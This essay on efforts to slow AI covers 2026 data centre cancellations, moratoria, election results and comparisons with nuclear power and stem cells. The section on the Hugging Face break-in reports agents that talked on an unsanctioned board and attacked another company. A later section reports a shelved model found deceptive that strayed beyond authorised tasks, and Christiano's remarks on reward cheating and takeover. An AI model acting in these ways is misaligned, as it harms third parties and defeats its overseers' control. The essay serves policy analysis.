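Opponents of data centers usually start with a council or county board, which can refuse a permit or change the zoning. Community opposition stopped 16 data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to figures from the company Relae in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five. More than 500 local jurisdictions had approved bans or moratoria before the November elections, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026).

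State politicians followed with more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on sites of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then imposed the country's first statewide moratorium by executive order on 14 July. For a year, the state will issue no discretionary permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more unless the application was already complete. Officials will use the time to write environmental standards, which makes the pause similar to the nuclear licensing delays after the Calvert Cliffs ruling.

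The pause in Texas affects far more capacity. In August Governor Greg Abbott, who had courted the industry, ordered regulators to audit every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main electric grid, according to WTOP's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). Data Center World reported an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the order put 49.8 GW of projects at risk, about a fifth of the American pipeline.

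Developers would probably never have built much of that capacity, since the grid operator was tracking requests for more than 474 GW, over five times the highest demand it had ever recorded. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that the order could delay about 300 large data centres but that many other projects fell outside it. A developer can avoid the order by building its own power station or choosing a place such as El Paso that uses a different grid. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits after Abbott's announcement.

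Companies can try to get around the dispute by generating power on site, but this may make it worse. It spares other customers the cost of new power lines, but companies often choose gas plants because they can get them quickly, and people now protest the exhaust too.

### How much building opponents have stopped

Several organisations count the projects that opponents have stopped, using different definitions. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports figures from Heatmap Pro, the news site's research service. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports an earlier count by the same service, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports a later one by Data Center Watch.

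| Period | Compiled by | Counted as | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro, in Gizmodo | Cancelled | 25 projects, 4.7 GW |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 projects, $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch, in Tom's Hardware | Blocked or delayed | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae, in McLaren | Stopped | 16 projects, $64 billion |
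| January–September 2026 | Heatmap Pro, in Heatmap | Cancelled | $260 billion |

Heatmap Pro's $260 billion is the best figure for 2026, because it covers nine months and leaves out projects that are only delayed. Its researchers survey public officials, regulatory filings and local news. They attribute half of the total, $130 billion, to the third quarter, but Relae found only $64 billion for that quarter, so the amount is uncertain. Heatmap Pro thinks its figure is too low, since only about 60 percent of projects disclose their cost.

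Developers started work in 2026 on data centres that will cost about $1 trillion to build and equip, according to the research firm Cleanview's analysis of satellite images in *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). The planned investment that opponents stopped was therefore worth about a quarter as much as the construction that began.

Heatmap Pro published no total in gigawatts for 2026, but Cleanview's figures allow a rough conversion. Developers started 38 GW in the latest 12 months, at least 25 GW of it since April, so they started between 25 and 38 GW in 2026. Dividing $1 trillion by that range gives $26 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $260 billion would have bought 6 to 10 GW, or 11 to 17 percent of the 58 GW now under construction in the United States. If some developers left the computers out of their announced costs, the cancelled capacity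 was larger.

These cancellations probably overstate the lasting loss. Cleanview notes that companies announce far more projects than they build, so some of the cancelled ones would have failed even without opposition. Other projects will move. The data center operator Digital Realty told Reuters that New York's pause would probably push investment out of the state. Sid Jha, who runs a climate risk company, made the same prediction in Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*. A comparison of states with and without pauses would therefore exaggerate the national loss.

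Opposition is also only one cause of delay. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the data centres due to open in 2026 would be late, and listed shortages of power and grid equipment as causes alongside community opposition (Hiar, 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). CBRE's *North America Data Center Trends H1 2026* (2026) attributes a brief dip in construction at the end of 2025 to power problems.

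Total construction slowed for a time in 2026. Developers started 11.7 GW in the second quarter and 8.4 GW in the third, a fall of 28 percent, though the third quarter was still 55 percent above the same period of 2025. In October they started 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly total on record. Three large buildings made up more than a third of that total, and if work on them had begun a month earlier, the third-quarter fall would have been half as big. Cleanview considers it too early to call the dip a trend, and nobody has shown that opponents caused it.

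### The November 2026 elections

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided local ballot measures about data centres. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) lists 41 measures, all but one of which led to restrictions. *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026) reports 44 successful restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. The totals differ because some outlets reported before all the results were in. The one measure that did not lead to restrictions was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a project was already under way and local leaders warned of lost revenue.

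Bans on data centres won by large margins in places with very different politics. They received 82 percent of the vote in Alhambra, a Democratic city in California, and 77 percent in Edgewater, a Republican city in Florida. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). But most of these places were small. Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted 265,967 votes on 47 measures in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an average of fewer than 6,000 each.

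The issue may have had more influence through the candidates. In an NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. The poll probably overstates the importance of data centres, since a voter can describe any number of issues as major. Nazzaro and Frazin point out that voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

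In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium on data centre construction and defeated Governor Greg Abbott, after dismissing his own pause as a pause in name only. It was a very bad election for Republicans, so either Democrat might have won without the issue. Still, other politicians may act as if Husted lost because of data centres. Before the vote, a Republican campaign memo had warned that if he lost and data centres were blamed, politicians across the country would avoid them.

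Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, and those states hold 41 percent of the country's planned data center capacity, according to Cleanview. Most of the pledges concern projects that have not started, so ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) forecasts that the roughly 70 GW already under construction will mostly go ahead, while the 276 GW still in planning is at risk from 2027. The capacity that opponents stopped in the first nine months of 2026 would be only 2 to 4 percent of those plans.

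### Whether opposition could spread from buildings to AI itself

The public is open to slowing AI more generally. In the polling centre AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8 percent said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll from the month before, in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

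People who think AI is moving too fast may disagree about what to do, and some of them must also be among the 79 percent who want their country to lead in it. Data centre opponents have a simple demand that a town council can grant, whereas a limit on training needs Congress or an international agreement. Slade and colleagues counted at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had backed a federal moratorium on data centres, fewer than a tenth of the members of Congress. President Trump, who could veto such a law, has said that communities refusing data centres want to be "backwards and poor".

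Kolb found that anti-nuclear movements tended to stop more reactors where the main parties were in conflict, which offers campaigners some encouragement. The parties are now in conflict over data centres, and Republicans are also divided among themselves, as Abbott's change of policy showed. No comparable split has yet appeared over whether companies may train more powerful models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

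An accident can bring in people whom a movement could not reach, as Chernobyl did for opponents of nuclear power. An AI incident in July 2026 might have done the same. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

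So far, the break-in has not affected AI the way nuclear accidents affected nuclear power. Germany began closing reactors within days of Fukushima. More than four months after the break-in, no government had ordered OpenAI to stop training models, and the company had released a new one. A slower reaction is still possible, like Italy's after Chernobyl.

The incident lacked several things that made nuclear accidents politically powerful. Reactor accidents forced people to leave their homes, while the damage at Hugging Face was on computers most voters had never heard of. People living near a German reactor could also imagine the same disaster there. AP-NORC's October figure does not show whether the break-in changed anyone's mind, because it comes from a single poll taken afterwards. Electricity bills were an easier subject for candidates who wanted to use public anger about AI in the autumn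 campaign.

The strongest official response came on 16 November, when California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The suit could matter even if OpenAI wins, as licensing cases did for nuclear companies, because an AI company that expects to defend its testing in court has a reason to test more cautiously. By early December, less than three weeks later, the suit had not visibly slowed anything.

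### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI did hold back a model that autumn, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

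OpenAI made this decision about its own product, and there is no good evidence that campaigners caused it. The company had a commercial reason to withhold a model that deceives its users. California's lawsuit came seven weeks after the news, so it cannot have influenced the decision. The break-in may have made the company more careful, and years of public argument about AI safety may have helped create the standards that the model failed. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. But campaigners could claim part of the credit only if OpenAI would have set weaker standards without their pressure, and nobody outside the company can check that.

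The delay was also short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, about a month after the planned date for the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when the company decided not to release it, so the decision delayed a product more than research.

### Effects on frontier research

Nobody has measured any slowdown that campaigners have caused in frontier research, the work of building the most capable models. All the leading American companies have faced the same letters, protests and hostile polls, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with, as there was in studies of the 2001 stem cell rule, which used foreign scientists. Campaigns may have had a small, unnoticed effect, for example if some talented people have declined to work for these companies. But the largest technology companies still plan to spend more than $800 billion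 on data centres and AI in 2026.

Opposition to data centres could affect research later by making computing power scarcer. Cleanview points out that a data centre opening today reflects a decision made two years ago, so most of the refusals of 2026 would not affect supply until about 2028. Steele puts vacancy at about 1 percent and says customers have already reserved 95 percent of the capacity under construction in North America, which leaves the market little spare capacity.

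Even then, training may be harder to obstruct than other uses of AI because a company can train a model far from its customers. ABI Research expects large training sites to move to remote places with their own power, to federal land, and to the Nordic region and the Gulf, where American town councils have no authority. If capacity runs short, each company will decide how to divide its computers between training new models and serving paying customers.

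## What the earlier cases can and cannot tell us about slowing AI

Nobody has shown that campaigners have slowed frontier AI research, so people debating whether anyone could slow it look to older technologies. They draw opposite conclusions from many of the same cases. Some think societies often hold back valuable technologies and could do so again. Their critics reply that researchers find ways around obstacles, that only worldwide coercion could keep AI stopped, or that stopping it would do more harm than good.

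### How common restraint is

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared AI might kill everyone would attempt extremely difficult technical projects to prevent it, yet dismissed slowing AI as impossible. She listed valuable technologies that she thought people had held back over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, GM food, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

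Grace's most useful example is human cloning and the genetic modification of babies. Hardly any country pursues either, although she thinks they could make a country more competitive and governments never explicitly coordinated to avoid them. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. So countries with very different politics can hold back from the same technology without a world government. But a country would wait at least twenty years for any advantage from edited babies, while an AI company can sell a new model as soon as it is ready.

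Harrison argues against Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur whose book *The Coming Wave* compares stopping AI to King Cnut ordering back the tide. Suleyman argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity have always spread eventually. Harrison replies that this can take a long time, and notes that the Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727. He also thinks electricity is the wrong comparison because individual tinkerers developed it, whereas a handful of huge companies build frontier AI, which gives campaigners clear targets.

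Harrison prefers to compare AI with technologies that people feared and that had powerful backers. Protesters in Soviet Kazakhstan forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, and the test site closed two years later. Harrison estimates that the Nuclear Freeze campaign in the United States in the 1980s raised the chance that President Reagan would turn towards arms control by 20 to 40 percentage points, though this, like his other estimates, is a personal judgement.

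These cases refute the claim that nobody ever stops a valuable technology, but they don't show how often campaigns succeed. Harrison looked for technologies that protesters might have helped to restrain, and Grace looked for ones that had slowed down. A fair test would also count the campaigns that achieved nothing. On Maas's account, there is also a bias towards undercounting successes, because people forget technologies that nobody built.

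Rick Korzekwa, who drew general lessons from Jeffrey Heninger's case studies for AI Impacts, expects the power of social norms to be the main lesson that carries over to AI. A chief executive who proposed building a reactor in defiance of the safety rules would ruin his reputation, and Korzekwa thinks the world would be much safer if people saw unauthorised AI development the same way. But he has doubts, because the taboo on geoengineering worked by keeping a small research community away from the subject, while AI already has a large body of research and many people who have staked their careers on it.

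### Research that flows round obstacles

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used stem cells to argue that regulation does not slow technical progress. He wrote that the dispute over embryos had "served only to accelerate other ways of accomplishing the same goal". He pointed to early success in turning skin cells directly into other cell types, and to new funding from Harvard and California. A year later Yamanaka announced his mouse results, which made Kurzweil's forecast look excellent.

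By 2020 Kurzweil had gone further. *Responses to contrarianism in AI* quotes him comparing ethical debates to stones in a stream, which the water runs around, and saying that they had not held up any of these technologies "for one week". But some were held up for much longer. American work on embryonic stem cells fell behind for a few years, a finished reactor at Seabrook stood idle for about four, and European farmers still grow almost no GM crops. Kurzweil himself conceded in 2005 that unnecessary restrictions, though temporary, could worsen the suffering of millions, which they could hardly do without causing delay.

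His argument works better for broad fields than for particular technologies. The American funding rule had little effect on biotechnology as a whole, and Italy maintained its electricity supply without reactors. But opponents of embryo research did not want to stop biotechnology, just as most people who want to slow AI do not want to stop computing.

Grace offers penicillin as a counterexample to another implication of the stream image, that economic forces push every useful idea forward. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year, yet nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939. That eleven-year delay happened without any opposition, which shows that demand alone does not guarantee fast development. AI is unlikely to be neglected in this way, though, because companies are already spending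 hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

### Whether a halt would need global coercion

In 2023, people who all thought AI was dangerous debated pausing it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire*.

Belrose argues that a government that kept building AI while others paused would gain wealth and military power, so some governments would refuse to join a pause or would break it secretly. The rest would have to fall behind or force them to stop. Enforcement would also get harder every year, as cheaper chips let smaller groups train powerful models. Belrose thinks any global authority able to prevent this would bring an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett, another participant, also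 stressed this danger in arguing against an indefinite pause.

Later critics make similar points. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, nobody could force a sufficiently powerful government to comply. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* attributes the problem to a lack of trust, since the United States would not accept a freeze unless it could confirm that China was honouring it.

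Grace questions whether countries are in an arms race at all, and uses a simple game to show why. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. Each player does better by building whatever the other does, so both build and both end up worse off than if neither had. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is some chance, p, of a disaster that costs each player 10 units. The average payoffs to one player are:

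| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10p | 9 − 20p |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 |

If p is 50 percent, each player should copy the other. Building is better if the other player builds (−6 against −10), but holding back is better if the other holds back (0 against −1). The game is still an arms race if p is below 45 percent, and neither player should build if it is above 90 percent.

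Grace chose these numbers only for illustration, and a loss of 10 is very small for human extinction. Suppose each player counts a disaster as a loss of 1,000 instead. If the other player holds back, a player should hold back too whenever p is above about 1 percent. But if the other builds, the player should build unless p is above 90 percent, as before, because the other's project has already created the danger. In this model, a government that fears AI has a strong reason to join a halt that others will keep, but almost no reason to halt alone.

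That conclusion depends on a second project adding no further danger. Grace also built a more detailed model in which a cautious player's safety research partly protects the rival too. In one of her examples, a player facing a reckless opponent should go as slowly as possible even though unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom. She says these models are probably not very good, but they show that racing isn't obviously the best response to a rival.

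If governments would slow AI only when they could see others doing the same, slowing it depends heavily on inspection. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many express doubt that software could be inspected the way nuclear material is. In one of the more hopeful works, a 2023 study, Mauricio Baker argues that governments could reduce the difficulties to a level that arms control has handled before if they concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Inspecting large data centres would be intrusive but would not require a police state.

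Nuclear history also shows when powerful states agree to limits. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as a way to preserve the American lead. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted fewer nuclear states. That treaty did not require the superpowers to stop improving their own weapons, whereas a halt to frontier AI would require the leading countries to stop improving their own systems.

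The coercion objection is therefore strong against a permanent ban but much weaker against a halt of a few years, while training still takes an enormous number of chips. Some supporters of a halt want one that is longer but not permanent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes that governments first build an "Off Switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use it. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards extinction as a likely result of building superhuman AI soon. They say a halt might have to last decades. By then, cheap hardware would have made Belrose's objection much harder to answer.

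### What waiting would cost

Slowing a technology can kill people who would otherwise have lived. Replacing German reactors with coal caused an estimated 1,100 deaths a year, and the ban on strep A trials may have caused many more. If advanced AI could cure major diseases, each year of delay would also cause deaths. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

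We can roughly estimate how much harm a delay could do. About 60 million people die each year, out of a little over 8 billion. If advanced AI would immediately prevent every death, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million preventable deaths, or about 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Even someone who cared only about people now living should accept the delay if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Counting the other benefits of AI would raise that threshold, and counting future generations would lower it a great deal.

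People who think the danger is serious therefore disagree mainly about whether a delay would reduce it at all, not about the size of the benefits. Belrose thinks a delay could increase the danger.

One of Belrose's reasons is that chips would keep improving during a pause. Their performance for a given price doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, they would be 16 times better by that measure after ten years, and companies could suddenly train far more capable models when the pause ended. This is a good argument against a long pause in training that lets chip development continue. Over three years, chips would improve only about 2.3-fold.

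Belrose also argues that safety researchers need advanced models to test their ideas on. Before 2020 they had no general-purpose models to study, and produced theories that Belrose considers mostly useless. When Belrose wrote, a pause would have left them with GPT-4, which seemed fairly well behaved. This objection has become weaker as AI has become more dangerous, because a pause now would leave researchers with plenty of misbehaviour to study, including agents that have broken into another company's computers.

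Grace hopes that society could keep some of the benefits by directing AI towards medicine without building powerful general agents. If so, the choice is less stark than one between curing cancer and surviving. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that restraint would delay benefits, but favours it in principle. It considers the hard questions to be practical ones, especially those that arise between countries.

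### Comparing the technologies point by point

| | Embryonic stem cells in the United States | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of money | The federal government, for many academic laboratories | Electricity companies and some governments | Private companies |
| What outsiders can see | Little | The whole plant | The building and perhaps the chips, but not the work |
| Who can do it | Laboratories in at least 24 countries | 34 countries have built plants | A handful of companies |
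| Who gains | Patients, if treatments work | Owners, and everyone who breathes cleaner air | Developers and their customers |
| Moving the work abroad | Fairly easy | Hard, because users need power nearby | Easy if the other country has chips and electricity |
| Effect of blocking use on research | Small, since there were no treatments to block | A slowdown, especially for new reactor types | Unclear |

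The main tactic against embryo research was to withhold public money, which would do little to slow AI companies that can fund their own research. Harrison suggests that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities dominated the research. The nuclear campaigns are a better guide to slowing AI companies, because the nuclear industry also had private money and was still delayed. AI companies likewise depend on permits and grid connections. An idle data centre loses money, as an idle reactor does, and its chips also go out of date.

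Nuclear power is only partly a guide to how easily AI could be monitored. Anyone can recognise a half-built reactor, but AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. Chips are easier to control, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and Hatz notes that several proposals treat them much as nuclear treaties treat uranium and plutonium. But chips aren't radioactive, so inspectors can't detect them as easily. Controlling chips also does less to stop theft, because someone who copies a trained model doesn't need the chips that trained it, while someone who steals a reactor design still has to build the reactor.

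Slowing AI should be easier because so few companies are at the frontier. Grace guesses that persuading the heads of the ten most important laboratories could achieve a substantial slowdown, though she admits to having little evidence. But other groups are close behind. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, as saying that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leaders stopped publishing as well as building, the followers might take longer to catch up, but they already know which methods work.

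Profit makes AI harder to slow than most of the earlier technologies. Korzekwa's biggest doubt about the AI Impacts cases is whether anyone was really tempted to pursue the technologies. Much of the benefit of nuclear power, for example, was cleaner air, which no company could sell, whereas an AI developer can charge for what its model does. But companies with large profits at stake have still lost. Harrison points out that Germany's 2010 decision to extend the lives of its reactors offered their owners about €73 billion in extra profits, and the government reversed it the next year. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003, and Monsanto ran a $5 million advertising campaign in Europe, but Europeans still refused GM crops.

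Relocation is a more serious problem for AI than it was for nuclear power, because Germans can use a model trained in Texas but could not run their factories on a reactor there. If some countries pause AI development, Belrose expects illegal laboratories there to rent computers in countries that don't, and the least cautious researchers to go to work for laboratories in those countries. Relocation would matter little to someone who objects to a data centre's noise, but for someone who fears losing control of AI, a careless laboratory abroad could be worse than a careful one at home.

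It is also unclear how far limits on deployment would slow AI research. With nuclear power, fewer plants meant less practice at building them and less demand for new designs. AI Impacts thinks developers might make dangerous systems with very little deployment, because they can test a model internally. They can also use it within the company to write code and run experiments for its successor. A ban on selling powerful models would reduce companies' income, and so eventually their research, but a company with patient investors could continue for years.

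### Another route to the same capability

Religious opponents of embryo research objected to destroying embryos, not to pluripotent cells or the treatments those cells might make possible, so iPS cells could satisfy these opponents.

Some objections to AI are of this kind. A neighbour who worries about water and electricity bills should be glad if engineers learn to train the same model in a much smaller data centre. But someone who fears what the model could do should be more worried, because more companies could afford to build it and inspectors would be less likely to notice. Kurzweil claimed that obstruction speeds up other routes, which was good news for patients waiting for cell therapies. If this is also true of AI, restricting data centres could encourage research that makes future restrictions useless.

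Algorithms and chips improve together, so the problem grows quickly. Suppose that better chips cut the cost of training a given model 16-fold over ten years, and that better algorithms halve the computing it needs every year. The second figure is only an assumption. Ten halvings reduce the computing needed by a factor of 1,024, so the total saving is about 16,000-fold, and a model that costs $1 billion to train today would then cost about $60,000. A halt would slow these improvements if investors and researchers left the field, but chips have many other buyers, and a few people could still find better algorithms.

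Companies could work around the usual proposals for a pause. According to Astral Codex Ten, participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed that a pause would ban frontier models, defined for example as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4. Belrose predicted that companies would respond by building models that technically fell under the limit but used their resources more efficiently. Legislators can lower the limit as algorithms improve, but they would have to keep up with the improvements.

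Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, wants to stop the other route as well by pausing progress on frontier algorithms, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. That fits the objection much better than a limit on data centres does, but it is harder to enforce from outside because researchers don't need planning permission to work on new ideas. Large experiments do need many chips, so inspectors could at least slow down the testing of those ideas.

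Opponents of a capability can still look for a bypass, but they need one that provides the benefits without the capability. The replacement of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in old refrigerators and spray cans that damaged the ozone layer, is an encouraging example. DuPont, a leading manufacturer, came to support international limits when it realised that it could profit from substitutes. Harrison sees no obvious substitute for frontier AI. Specialised medical systems might replace part of it, but customers want general models largely because one model can do many different jobs.

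### When most projects stop but one continues

Opponents of nuclear power could achieve a lot without winning completely. AI Impacts observes that someone worried about nuclear waste probably thinks two plants are about twice as bad as one. American companies cancelled 108 of 237 planned reactors. If all the reactors would have been equally risky, the cancellations removed about 46 percent of the accidents and waste expected from the planned reactors.

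AI may be different because a single powerful system might be enough to cause a worldwide disaster. Suppose ten developers are each going to build such a system, and each has an independent chance p of losing control of it. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. The table shows what campaigners would achieve by stopping some of the developers.

| Developers who continue | If p is 1% | If p is 20% |
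|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 89% |
| 5 | 5% | 67% |
| 1 | 1% | 20% |

Stopping half of all AI projects halves the danger if each project is fairly safe, much as with reactors, but removes only a quarter of it if each is very dangerous. The nuclear comparison is therefore weakest in the second case, which is the one campaigners fear most.

Developers also use similar methods, so their failures would probably not be independent. In the extreme case, either every system is controllable or none is. Stopping nine out of ten developers would then not change the chance of disaster, and would help only if the tenth took longer to finish. AI Impacts concludes that if one system can endanger the world, matching the success of the campaign against nuclear power would not be enough. Partial success would still be useful against harms that grow with use, such as fraud or lost jobs, and it might provide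 more time.

### What a short delay would have to achieve

How much a delay matters depends on the technology. The American stem cell rule may have reduced national research by one to three years' worth, spread over a longer period. Developing treatments took more than two decades, so the delay made little visible difference to patients.

A delay of the same length would matter much more if Christiano is right about AI. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens in the world and no government can stop them. He also saw no evidence that progress would slow by itself in the next four years.

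His estimate is a judgement with no mathematical model behind it. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. In the lectures he said the odds would be roughly even if companies developed AI as fast as they could, though he expected them to go slower. Someone who finds even 15 percent far too high can still accept that three years is a long time in this field.

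Most of the earlier campaigns took much longer than three years to win anything large. Protesters occupied the planned reactor site at Wyhl in 1975, and Germany closed its last reactor in 2023. The campaign against GM food in Europe was unusually quick, turning public opinion between 1996 and 1999. Governments acted within days after Fukushima, but German campaigners had spent decades building opposition to nuclear power. If the danger from AI is three years away, a movement that is only now gathering support may win too late.

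A pause in AI development also has to leave AI easier to control, or it only postpones the disaster. Yudkowsky makes this objection, predicting that if the careful companies held back, a careless one would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Supporters of the stem cell rule needed no plan for the time researchers lost, because they wanted scientists to leave embryos alone permanently.

Grace replies that a year's delay is worth having, because in that time safety research continues, relations between governments can improve, and public opinion can shift quickly, as it did in February 2020 when covid spread. Even a small reduction in risk each year would soon add up. Nobody knows whether researchers could remove a fifth of the remaining risk each year, but if they did so for three years, a 15 percent chance of disaster would fall to about 8 percent.

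Christiano is more specific about what to do with the time. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano argues that slowing down now would give companies and governments time to prepare to stop later, when stopping matters most. Security comes early on the list because a dangerous system could be stolen even if the laboratory that built it held it back. Companies also need ways to notice when they are losing control of a model. Christiano thinks that current training rewards models for high scores, which leads some of them to cheat, and that punishing them can teach them to cheat more cleverly. Safety researchers would have to find a better approach.

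Some people would rather delay AI later, when researchers could learn more from more advanced systems. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, suggests that this plan is risky. Hatz describes a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies obtained the project's secrets despite tight security at Los Alamos. Ord expects key ideas about AI to leak in the same way, leaving rivals close behind and the leader with very little time for safety work at the end.

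Nuclear licensing gives some reason to think people can use a delay well. The long hearings on emergency cooling produced new safety standards, and reactors with longer licensing reviews later reported slightly fewer incidents. But the regulators already had the power to demand changes before a plant opened. No American agency has that power over the training of frontier models, so campaigners would have to spend part of any delay creating one that does.

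Waiting for clearer evidence before creating such powers is also risky. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could permanently lose the ability to restrain AI, and may not recognise this when it happens. Barnett therefore recommends measures that impose relatively little burden now and keep the option of a halt open. Someone who doubts Christiano's forecast could also support these measures, because they would not commit any government to a halt.
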